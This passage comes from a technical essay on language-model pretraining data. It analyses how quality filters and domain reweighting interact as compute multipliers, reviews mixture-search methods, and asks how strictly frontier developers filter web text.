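A quality filter also changes the domain mixture, because some topics and formats have a larger share of high-scoring pages than others. Developers also adjust the mixture directly, and some report that this reduces training compute by a factor of two or three. Multiplying that factor by the one for a quality filter would count part of the gain twice.

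### How a filter changes the mixture

If domain d has share h_d of the training text, the probability of drawing document x is

p(x) = Σ h_d · p_d(x)

where p_d(x) is the probability of drawing x from within domain d. Reweighting changes the shares h_d but still takes a random sample of each domain. Choosing better documents within a domain changes p_d and leaves the shares alone. A quality filter with a single cutoff for the whole pool does both. If it keeps a share k_d of domain d and a share k of the pool, the domain's new share is h_d × k_d/k.

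Suppose a filter keeps 10% of a pool, including 40% of the science pages and 2% of the celebrity news. If science was 5% of the pool and celebrity news was 20%, they make up 20% and 4% of the filtered data, proportions the developer never chose.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how much this hidden reweighting contributes. They used a large language model to define 24 topics, such as health and politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorials and comment sections. They then used a small classifier to label 200 billion tokens of cleaned and deduplicated web text. For two quality filters, they calculated the share of each topic and format in the text the filter selected, then drew random documents in the same proportions. The table shows average accuracy across nine benchmarks for 1-billion-parameter models trained on 29 billion tokens.

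| Training text | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM-Baseline classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the pool | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Random documents in the filter's proportions | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| Documents chosen by the filter | 54.2 | 55.1 |

The topic and format proportions alone reproduced 84% of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's gain but only 35% of the DCLM-Baseline classifier's. Most of the DCLM-Baseline gain therefore came from choosing better documents within each topic and format, or from features the labels don't capture, such as spelling mistakes and factual errors.

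### Methods for finding a mixture

Trying many mixtures at full scale would be too expensive, so developers use small models to choose one. An influential early method is *DoReMi*, by Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023). It first trains a small reference model on the default mixture. It then trains a second small model, giving more weight during training to the domains where that model's loss is furthest above the reference model's. The average weights from this second run become the mixture for the large model. The method needs no benchmarks because its objective is only to avoid doing badly on any domain.

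Most later methods use regression instead:

1. Train many small models, each on a different mixture.
2. Fit a formula or a set of decision trees that predicts a model's loss or score from its mixture.
3. Search for the mixture with the best prediction and use it for the large model.

*RegMix* (2024) popularised this approach with 512 small models and 17 domains. *CLIMB* (2025) creates its own domains by grouping documents with similar embeddings. It then searches in rounds, using earlier results to choose which mixtures to try next, and needs only 112 small models.

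Wettig and colleagues applied the *RegMix* method separately to their topics and formats, training 512 models of 50 million parameters each time. They then multiplied the topic shares by the format shares, which is reasonable because topic and format are almost independent in web text. Automatic clusters mostly captured topic and missed format. Reweighting the clusters raised average accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with 3.0 points for reweighting topics and formats together.

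Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, added the mixture to the usual loss formula:

L = E + 1/(Σ C_i·h_i^(g_i)) + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here h_i is the share of domain i, and the constants C_i and g_i describe how much that domain helps on a chosen target text. In this version, the best mixture is the same at every scale. A second version lets A and B depend on the mixture too, so the best shares can change with model size and training length. The simpler version predicted the language models' losses better on most domains.

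*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), which describes the mixing method behind Olmo 3, reports the clearest speed-up from that year. It compares the main design choices of earlier regression methods. Models with 1 million parameters were poor guides to the ranking of mixtures at 1 billion parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.73, while models with at least 15 million reached about 0.89 or more. The number of small models needed grew in proportion to the number of domains, at about three per domain. The method also limits how often a run may repeat each domain's data.

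Two other recent papers try to reduce the compute needed for the search or make it more accurate, but neither result is a compute multiplier. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) merges existing models in different proportions instead of training a new one for each candidate mixture. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a formula whose mixtures gave lower perplexity than those from *RegMix* or from Shukor and colleagues' simpler formula in all four of the paper's settings.

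| Method | Final model | Comparison | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DoReMi* | 8 billion parameters | Default weights of the Pile | 2.6 times fewer training steps |
| *RegMix* | 1 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens | 64 other mixtures | Best of those tried |
| *CLIMB* | 1 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | Llama 3.2 1B | 2.0% higher average score |
| Wettig and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, 29 billion tokens | Random sample of cleaned web text | 3.0 points |
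| Shukor and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, 150 billion tokens | Standard weights of SlimPajama, a mixed dataset | 6 points on a set of core tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Domains in proportion to their size | 3.05 times fewer training steps |

Only the first and last rows convert directly into a compute multiplier, and both depend heavily on the comparison mixture. Chen and colleagues combined web pages with code and scientific papers, then tested the models on 52 tasks that included mathematics and programming. Sampling each domain in proportion to its size is a weak baseline for such tests because it gives a model little code. The comparison in *CLIMB* is even less controlled, because Llama 3.2 1B differs in much more than its mixture.

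The reported gains also leave out the compute used to search for a mixture. The 1,024 small models behind Wettig and colleagues' combined mixture took about 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP by the formula C = 6ND, more than the 2.4 × 10^20 for a final run at this scale. Shukor and colleagues' small runs took about four times as much compute as their 7-billion-parameter run, although they later found that 10 to 20 mixtures were enough to fit their formula. Chen and colleagues' best method needed 272 small runs, which together took roughly a quarter of the final run's compute. Any of these searches would take little compute relative to training a much larger final model.

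### Tests of whether the gains add up

Wettig and colleagues also combined their mixture with each quality filter. They used the mixture to set the number of tokens from each domain, then took the highest-scoring documents in that domain. They had optimised the mixture for two of the nine benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag, so the last column gives the average gain on the other seven.

| Quality filter | Without the mixture | With the mixture | Gain from the mixture | Gain on the other seven |
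|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 54.2 | 56.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| DCLM-Baseline classifier | 55.1 | 56.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If the gains were independent, adding the mixture would raise each filter's score by 3.0 points, to 57.2 and 58.1. Both combinations scored lower than this. On the seven benchmarks that the mixture did not target, it kept about half of its gain when added to the FineWeb-Edu classifier and about a fifth when added to the DCLM-Baseline classifier.

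The pattern is a little surprising because the FineWeb-Edu classifier gets more of its benefit from changing the mixture, so we might expect it to overlap more with an explicit mixture. But the proportions it produced were poor for some tests. It lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5 to 56.0, and imposing the optimised mixture raised the score to 62.5. An explicit mixture can thus correct the proportions a filter produces as well as duplicate them. The differences between the two filters are also only a point or two, so repeating the experiment might reverse their order.

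Part of the overlap between filtering and reweighting comes from the limited size of the pool. The final run used 29 billion of the pool's 200 billion tokens, or 14.5%. The search for topic and format shares let a domain's share rise to as much as 6.5 times its original level. At that limit, the run needs 94% of the domain's text, so the quality filter can reject almost none of it. A larger pool would leave more room for both filtering and reweighting.

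*Olmo 3* describes a similar test with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. One run changed only the mixture, another only repeated high-quality documents more often, and a third did both. On question answering, the loss was 1.005 bits per byte with the changed mixture alone, 1.022 with repetition alone and 0.993 with both. The combination also did best on mathematics and code. The two methods therefore have partly different effects, but the overlap between their gains cannot be measured because every run used at least one of them.

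In DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues tested a different kind of mixing at the 1B-1x scale, replacing a third of the web text with books, Wikipedia, scientific papers, code and answers from Stack Exchange. These curated sources raised the score for RefinedWeb from 25.1 to 26.5 but lowered it for the more strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline from 31.1 to 29.9. The experiment used only one set of proportions, and the scores came from tests with little mathematics or code, so a developer who wants a good programming model should still add code.

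### A two-by-two design

To avoid double counting, a developer needs four sets of training runs on data from the same pool: with neither method, with the filter alone, with the mixture alone, and with both. Each set should include runs at several compute budgets. The invented figures below give the compute, in arbitrary units, that each set needs to reach the same score.

| | Original mixture | New mixture |
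|---|---|---|
| No filter | 30 | 20 |
| Filter | 12 | 10 |

The filter alone has a multiplier of 30/12, or 2.5, and the mixture alone has one of 30/20, or 1.5. If their effects were independent, the combined multiplier would be 3.75 and training would take only 8 units. It actually takes 10, so the combined multiplier is 3.

After filtering, the mixture saves only a factor of 12/10, or 1.2. A developer who already filters should use this figure when deciding whether to search for a mixture. If the mixture is applied first, the filter saves a factor of 20/10, or 2. Both orders give the same total, since 2.5 × 1.2 and 1.5 × 2 are both 3. If each method needs a single number, one option is the geometric mean of its two multipliers, which is about 2.2 for the filter and 1.3 for the mixture. Before rounding, these also multiply to 3.

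A fifth set of runs, on random documents in the filter's domain proportions, would show how much of the filter's gain of 2.5 comes from its hidden change to the domain mixture. It would also help to search for the best mixture again after filtering, because the best shares for filtered text may differ from those for the original pool. Wettig and colleagues used the same mixture for both, so their combined scores may be slightly lower than the best possible.

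### The limits of reweighting

Reweighting the domains of a fixed crawl does not raise the crawl's ceiling, which already covers every possible selection of documents. If the run is short enough to avoid repetition, a developer can produce any new mixture by selection alone, dropping documents at random from some domains. BETR's 4.7 and Chen and colleagues' 3.05 should not be multiplied to get a saving of about 14 times, because BETR already shifts the mixture towards pages that resemble benchmark questions, and much of Chen and colleagues' figure may come from code and scientific papers outside the crawl.

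Reweighting domains also has a lower maximum gain than filtering individual pages, because it keeps the good and bad pages within a domain together. If each token has a fixed value, the maximum gain from reweighting is the average value in the best domain divided by the average value in the pool. Dividing the text into smaller domains can raise this limit, but it makes the best mixture harder to find. Treating all 576 combinations of topic and format as separate domains would require more than 1,700 small models, at three per domain.

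With unlimited text, the compute multiplier from a better mixture could grow with compute. In Shukor and colleagues' simpler formula, a worse mixture adds a fixed amount to the loss at any run size. Suppose this amount is 0.01, and each run's loss above its own minimum falls with compute as C^−0.155, which follows from the original Chinchilla exponents. When the better run is 0.2 above its minimum, the run with the worse mixture needs about 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss. When the better run is 0.1 above, it needs about 2.0 times as much.

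Scarce domains work in the opposite direction. If no domain may appear more than k times, a run of R tokens on a pool of P tokens can raise any domain's share by at most a factor of

kP/R

The pool for Olmo 3 has 9.3 trillion tokens, and the final mixture has 5.9 trillion. With a limit of four passes over the data, a domain could grow to up to 6.3 times its original share. With 20 trillion training tokens, the maximum would be 1.9 times, and with 37 trillion, every domain would have to keep its original share. Filtering first shrinks the pool, so a strict filter leaves less room for reweighting. Olmo 3's developers allowed about four to seven passes. They trained on a set of mathematical web pages about 4.5 times, which raised its share from 0.4% to 2.6%.

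As Chen and colleagues relaxed the maximum number of passes from two to no limit, the predicted best mixture included steadily more text on software development. The share of literature fell, which suggests that it had partly been substituting for the more useful software text.

It may be useful to repeat a few small domains more times when they are part of a large mixture. Sedova and colleagues combined ordinary web text with limited amounts of both Wikipedia and scientific papers. The best number of passes over the scarce domains reached about 30 for the smallest sets and stayed below 7 for sets 25 times larger. They judged this only by loss on the scarce domains.

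Repetition also makes small experiments misleading. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles with web text and looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on other Wikipedia articles. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best web share in a run one-sixteenth of the final length was 85 percentage points lower than at full length. Almost pure Wikipedia worked best in the short run because the articles barely had to be repeated. At full length, the same mixture would repeat them 16 times as often, and mostly web text worked best.

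Their remedy is to shrink the scarce dataset by the same factor as the training run, so that both runs repeat it equally often. This reduced the error to 10 percentage points. It worked less well for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, where the error rose from 25 to 55 points. Developers who use very small models to choose a mixture therefore also need to check it with a larger model.

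## How much of the ceiling open datasets have used

Since 2019, developers of open datasets have changed the pages they collect, the programs that extract the text, the mixture of sources and the filters, often all at once. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), a study on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, measured the combined effect of these changes and compared it with that of better model designs. The 2025 dataset had a compute multiplier of 12.0 over the 2019 one.

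### Seven recipes and seven datasets

The researchers picked one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the architecture, the method for adjusting the parameters and the training settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets run from OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training text, to Ultra-FineWeb.

They trained all 49 combinations once with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. For the multipliers, they trained models at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, with at least three runs for each point on the curves. Every run used the same tokenizer, and they looked for the compute-optimal model size for each recipe and dataset. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions.

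| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier at 10^19 FLOP | Average per year | Interval for the yearly figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45–1.57 |
| Newer recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19–1.29 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

For the last row, the study gives only a yearly factor of 1.57, which compounds to about 15 over six years. The researchers describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. But if independent gains of 12.0 and 3.7 were multiplied, the total would be about 44, not 15. With the 2025 data, the newer recipe seems to reduce compute by only a further factor of about 1.25, so the two gains overlap a lot when measured in compute.

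Progress was not steady from year to year. Models trained on the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources, did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText. The researchers suggest that the Pile's patents, legal opinions, code and scientific papers do little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They also had to extrapolate to get the Pile's multiplier. Its low ranking is probably not just a result of using small training runs, though. *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens from each of nine datasets, and the Pile again scored below the filtered web datasets.

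At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest compute budget in the Dwarkesh Podcast study is enough to train a model with only about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Dataset rankings can change in longer runs. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu beats the less selective FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion tokens, but FineWeb is ahead on HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande after 380 billion.

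The researchers expect better data to matter less for large models, which have spare capacity for junk. They also warn that another choice of datasets or benchmarks would have changed the result, and that small runs miss much of the value of model research. Many innovations in model design keep very large runs from failing, and that benefit doesn't appear as a saving in small runs that were never at risk. They did not test synthetic text or text from new sources. Most of their datasets are selections from the same Common Crawl, which they describe as a finite stock: "there is only so far we can push this lever".

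### Why 12.0 is not a filtering multiplier

The 12.0 figure compares two selections from different pools, whereas a filtering multiplier compares a selection with the pool it came from. OpenWebText was already curated in 2019, containing only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, after deduplication and filtering. The figure therefore excludes any efficiency gain from that curation, and a comparison with a raw crawl might give a larger number.

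Other differences make the figure larger than the gain from filtering alone. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, while Ultra-FineWeb has about 1 trillion English tokens, selected from FineWeb's 15 trillion (roughly 7%). A filter that kept 7% of OpenWebText would leave about 0.6 billion tokens, a tenth of what the largest run needs. The larger crawl therefore helped by making such strict selection possible, even though neither dataset ran out of text. Extraction programs also improved over these years, and in the DataComp-LM experiments better extraction raised scores about as much as a good classifier did.

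Some of the gain probably comes from choosing text that suits the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues chose their classifier's positive examples by how much they raised benchmark scores. To test each candidate text, they took a 1-billion-parameter model that was nearly finished after 1.1 trillion tokens and trained it on 10 billion more, 30% of them from the candidate text. Each test took about 110 hours of processor time, compared with 1,200 for training a new model on 100 billion tokens, so they could test many candidates.

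### Calculating the share used

To say how far a filter has come, we can compare its multiplier with the ceiling for the same pool, measure and budget:

share used = log(multiplier so far)/log(ceiling)

We use logarithms because savings multiply. If the ceiling is 9, a filter with a multiplier of 3 is halfway there, since another factor of 3 remains. The DCLM-Baseline classifier has a measured multiplier of 2.6 over the cleaned pool DCLM-RefinedWeb. Our best estimate of its share of the ceiling depends on the ceiling we assume.

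| Assumed ceiling | Where it comes from | Share used | Factor remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | BETR aimed at 39 other benchmarks | 84% | 1.2 |
| 4.7 | BETR aimed at the ten test benchmarks | 62% | 1.8 |
| 10 | Reciprocal bound for keeping a tenth of the text | 41% | 3.8 |

The first two ceilings are the best results so far, so a better filter would raise them and lower the share. The classifier has therefore used at most 62% of the ceiling on those ten benchmarks. The bound of 10 would also rise, to 33, for a filter that keeps 3% of the pool, which would put the share at 27%.

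The same classifier has a multiplier of 1.9 over Nemotron-CC, where BETR again reaches 4.7, so its share of the ceiling there is 41%. In that pool, its share of the best known saving is about half on ARC-Easy and slightly negative on PIQA, where the text it selected needed more compute than the unfiltered text. A single percentage for "open data" would hide these differences. The 12.0 can't be used in the formula with a ceiling of 4.7, which would give 161%, because the two numbers refer to different pools.

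### Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025

If the yearly gains were levelling off, the shape of the curve might reveal the ceiling without any need for a better filter. The problem is that curves with very different ceilings can fit the same history. Let t be the number of years since 2019 and M the multiplier. An exponential curve that reaches 12.0 in 2025 is

M = 12^(t/6)

A curve that levels off at a ceiling K is

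log M = log K × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where τ sets how quickly the gains slow down. The study publishes the intermediate multipliers only as points on a graph, so the curves below are fitted to the two endpoints, a multiplier of 1 in 2019 and 12.0 in 2025. For any ceiling above 12, some value of τ makes the curve pass through both. A ceiling of 20 needs a τ of 3.4 years, and a ceiling of 100 needs 7.7.

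| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 2025 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2028 | 42 | 24 | 16 |
| 2031 | 144 | 38 | 18 |

Having all seven points would be of limited help. Suppose the true multipliers lay exactly on the curve with a ceiling of 20. An exponential fitted to the seven yearly values would grow by a factor of 1.50 a year, almost the same as the published 1.51, and would typically miss a point by a factor of only 1.2. The real data are much noisier than that. The Pile has a multiplier below 1, so it misses all three curves by a factor of at least 1.5, whichever year it represents. Choosing another dataset for one of the years could bend the curve either way.

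Exponential growth can't continue indefinitely on a fixed crawl, because the ceiling is finite. But the seven datasets did not all come from the same crawl, so even a well-measured levelling off would reflect the combined effect of larger crawls, better extraction and better filters, rather than the limit of any one of them.

### Gains between successive datasets since 2024

A more direct check is to train the same model on several recent datasets and see whether each new one improves on the last by less. Li, Zhou and colleagues did this to test their own dataset, CuraWeb, using models with 3 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. Dolma 3 is the training set of Olmo 3. The last two columns, calculated from their results, separate scores on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro from scores on the other seven tests.

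| Dataset | Average of ten benchmarks | GSM8K, MMLU and MMLU-Pro | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | 44.3 | 13.6 | 57.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline (2024) | 46.3 | 18.0 | 58.4 |
| Nemotron-CC (2025) | 45.7 | 16.3 | 58.4 |
| Dolma 3 (2025) | 45.3 | 18.8 | 56.7 |
| CuraWeb (2026) | 48.1 | 23.4 | 58.6 |

DCLM-Baseline had the highest average score for two years, until CuraWeb beat it by 1.8 points. About nine tenths of that gain comes from the three tests in the middle column. On the other seven, which include reading comprehension and everyday reasoning, CuraWeb is only 0.3 points ahead, which could easily be chance. Choosing the three tests with the largest gains exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but the table still suggests that progress has almost stopped on general language tests and continues on exams and mathematics.

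CuraWeb's advantage does not seem to shrink in longer runs. After 1 trillion training tokens, it led DCLM-Baseline by 1.95 points. Scores usually rise more slowly late in training, so a constant lead in points probably means the compute multiplier did not shrink.

Nezhurina and colleagues found a different order but a similar pattern. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens from each of three datasets. The average score over 11 tests was 60% for FineWeb-Edu, 64% for DCLM-Baseline and 67% for the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC. Without MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the averages are about 67%, 68% and 69%. They believe that MMLU scores at this model size respond strongly to instruction-style text, which is plentiful in the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC. Su and colleagues reported a gain of 5.6 points on MMLU over DCLM-Baseline for an 8-billion-parameter model, but part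 of that gain may also come from rewritten text rather than selection.

The comparison by Nezhurina and colleagues also gives a reason to distrust small runs that seem to show no progress. The gaps between most datasets widened as the models grew. MixtureVitae, which includes a lot of mathematics, code and instructions, ranked near the bottom for models with 130 million parameters but was about level with FineWeb-Edu for models with 1.7 billion.

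Successive datasets may also have different strengths, so combining them may help. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on 350 billion tokens of either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Baseline. Training on FineWeb-Edu gave higher scores on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, while DCLM-Baseline gave higher scores on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM-Baseline nearly matched the better dataset on almost all of these tests.

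Few of these comparisons give a compute multiplier. BETR's is 1.8 over the DCLM-Baseline classifier, and *FLUX*'s is about 1.5 over the DCLM-Baseline pipeline. A third can be calculated from *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to do the extraction and cleaning itself. For each page, the model removes the menus and then keeps, edits, deletes or rewrites the text.

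When both started from the same 17.7 billion tokens, this method scored 27.3 with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 31.8 with a 2.8-billion-parameter one, while the best other method scored 26.2 and 30.7. Scores rose by about 2.3 points per doubling of compute, so this lead corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.4, which includes the effect of rewriting.

The methods behind the 1.8, 1.5 and 1.4 gains each started from an older baseline and none built on the one before, so the figures don't show that returns are shrinking. The gains could overlap almost completely or hardly at all. There are signs of both a limit and room for improvement. When Wang and colleagues retrained their classifier on its own selections, only the first round helped, and some later rounds made the models worse. Yu and colleagues had a large language model judge 5,000 pages, and of the pages each standard cleaning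 rule rejected, it judged between 31% and 65% worth keeping, depending on the rule.

### Data and the wider question of software progress

The result of 12.0 against 3.7 is also relevant to a dispute about why the compute needed for a given ability has fallen so fast. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho guesses that better software has reduced this compute about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho finds it hard to believe that model designs have changed enough to explain this, and thinks most of the gain may come from data.

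Ho credits the best argument for this view to the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers have moved from barely curated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells human-written training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025. Ho thinks the strongest point is that models can learn from the output of better models. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

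Even if Millidge and Ho are right, that tells us little about filtering, because expert answers, synthetic text and learning from a stronger model all add text that the crawl never contained. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post about what has made language models more efficient, also tells us little about filtering. It includes a quick check on its argument using nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 at about 1/600 of the training cost. Its rough guess is that a factor of 8 comes from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from more efficient code. The 8 is close to the 12.0 and also compares Reddit-linked pages with a modern filtered dataset, FineWeb-Edu, but nobody ran an experiment to measure it.

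The main rival explanation is that a few changes in model design save more compute as training runs grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. Most of the rest came from balancing model size and training tokens better. Ho calls the extrapolation behind these figures heroic, since it extends small experiments by five orders of magnitude.

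The Dwarkesh Podcast study could not have detected either of these gains, because all seven recipes use Transformers and the researchers gave every run its own compute-optimal size. Its figure of 3.7 therefore covers only the smaller improvements that remained. Fogelson, a coauthor of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, stresses that the paper does not claim that data must account for the gains its experiments leave unexplained.

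Some evidence suggests that even these smaller improvements add up to more than 3.7. In a public contest described by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, participants train a small model to a fixed loss on FineWeb as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Because the target is a loss on a fixed dataset, a better web filter can explain little of this. But some of the speed-up comes from using the chips more efficiently rather than from needing fewer operations, and tricks tuned for one small model may not work on large ones. METR also cites two analyses which found that efficiency per FLOP has grown by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year since GPT-2, which would be a factor of 17 to 24 over six years.

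It is hard to tell from published models whether a gain in efficiency came from better data or better algorithms. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, used about a tenth as much compute as two families of 2023 models to reach the same HellaSwag scores. The commenter sees this as a sign of better algorithms. The post's author replied that Gopher's private training set had about 20 times as much text from books as the Pile, which both of the other families used. Either explanation could be right, and testing them would require training the same model on both datasets, which only DeepMind could do.

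## Inferring how frontier developers filter

DeepMind never released Gopher's training text, and most frontier developers today don't release theirs either. Outsiders have to infer how strictly these companies filter from the few figures they publish, often little more than the total number of training tokens. Those figures can rule out some explanations but usually fit more than one.

### What developers disclose

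The strongest evidence comes from technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These reports vary greatly in detail. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed, and covers Soofi S, a model from a publicly funded German consortium. The report lists the size of every source and how many times each was repeated.

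Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a training run of 20 trillion tokens. Web pages and text rewritten from them made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the last 5 trillion, or about 9.3 trillion in total.

DeepSeek discloses less. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, over twice the 14.8 trillion used for DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. The only web filter it describes removes "batched auto-generated and templated content". The data section does not give the share of text from the web, the share that survived filtering or the number of times text was repeated.

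Some descriptions of filtering sound strict but don't show what share of the pages was kept. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) used language models to score every web page on qualities such as factual accuracy and information density, and kept only those rated "high-quality", which could be 5% of the pages or 50%. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) is more specific about synthetic text, which supplied 4.5 trillion of the model's 19.7 trillion tokens.

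Older models fit the same pattern. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens, about half of them general knowledge. Meta's own report describes deduplication across the whole dataset and quality classifiers trained on Llama 2's judgements, but doesn't state how much text these steps removed. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in three stages.

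| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15.6 | 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, 8% multilingual |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 | Text in 119 languages |
| Solar Open (2026) | 19.7 | 23% synthetic text |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash (2026) | 20.7 | Web pages in English and Chinese, among other sources |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 20 | 46% original and rewritten web pages |
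| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 | Web pages, code, mathematics and long documents |
| Soofi S (2026) | 26.7 | A full list of sources and repeats |

Developers do not always disclose more about newer models. Alibaba published neither a token count nor a technical report for Qwen3.8, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026). That paper tries to estimate from the model's released parameters how often certain tokens appeared in training. Without a total token count, it can give its main results only per trillion training tokens.

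Closed developers publish even less. The system cards for the 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mention filtering or deduplication only in general terms. In 2025, Fang and colleagues complained that frontier developers were not open about their filtering pipelines, citing reports from Google, OpenAI and Meta, among others.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. But on the European Commission's template, developers report the amount of text only in broad bands, the highest being above 10 trillion tokens. Every model in the table would fall into that band. Lawsuits have mostly revealed where developers got their text rather than how they filtered it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for example, a 2025 ruling describes how the company bought and scanned millions of printed books.

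Company statements are the weakest evidence because they rarely separate the effect of data from the effects of other changes. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, claimed that it trained its Kimi K3 model about 2.5 times as efficiently as the previous generation. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the company credited changes to the architecture as well as better training and data recipes. Its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), left further details to a later technical report.

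Architecture alone can produce a gain of nearly that size. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model with a different architecture from Olmo 3 but almost the same training configuration. The model matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer, or multipliers of about 1.5 and 2.0. If Moonshot's new architecture helped as much, everything else would account for a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6.

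### Four ways to reach 15 trillion tokens

If a developer reports training on 15 trillion tokens of English web text, it used about 3.9 times as much as the 3.8 trillion in the strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline. The extra text could come from a looser filter, repetition, a private crawl or synthetic text.

The Olmo 3 pipeline shows how much English text a loose filter could keep. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl. Simple rules and an English classifier reduced these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. After the developers also cut repeated passages, 8.1 trillion tokens remained. That is nearly twice the distinct web text in Nemotron-CC, but only about half of 15 trillion.

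A developer could therefore keep every clean, distinct English page in Common Crawl and still fall well short. Keeping duplicates could make up the difference. If copies are about as long as other documents, the Olmo 3 pool had around 37 trillion tokens before deduplication. A developer could easily take 15 trillion tokens from that, but many of the pages would be copies of each other. So a looser filter alone explains the total only if the data contains a lot of hidden repetition.

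Training on 15 trillion tokens from DCLM-Baseline would take about four passes over the dataset. Because it contains only about 1.0 trillion distinct tokens, the model would train on a typical passage about 15 times.

**A private crawl.** DCLM-Baseline is 1.6% of the raw crawl it was filtered from. At that rate, a developer would need about 950 trillion raw tokens to end up with 15 trillion. Epoch AI's median estimate for the whole indexed web is 510 trillion, although the two figures count repeated visits to the same page differently. A private crawl is therefore more likely to supply part of the extra text than all of it.

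For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues had a language model rewrite 451 billion tokens of high-quality text in five ways. This produced 1.54 trillion synthetic tokens, or 3.4 for each original token. Applying the same method to DCLM-Baseline would add about 13 trillion tokens, more than enough to reach 15 trillion.

Mixtures of these explanations fit too. Two passes over DCLM-Baseline, 3.7 trillion tokens of lower-ranked pages and 3.7 trillion synthetic tokens also add up to 15 trillion. The total rules out only a single pass over a dataset like DCLM-Baseline. A few more disclosures would narrow the possibilities:

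| Disclosure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Distinct tokens after removing near-copies from the whole dataset | Whether duplicates inflate the total |
| Number of passes over each source | How much text the developer repeated on purpose |
| Share of a cleaned, named pool that the classifier keeps | How strict the filter is |
| Origin and dates of each crawl | Whether the developer has pages that Common Crawl lacks |
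| Tokens written by language models | How much of the total is synthetic |

### Two developers, one source of web text

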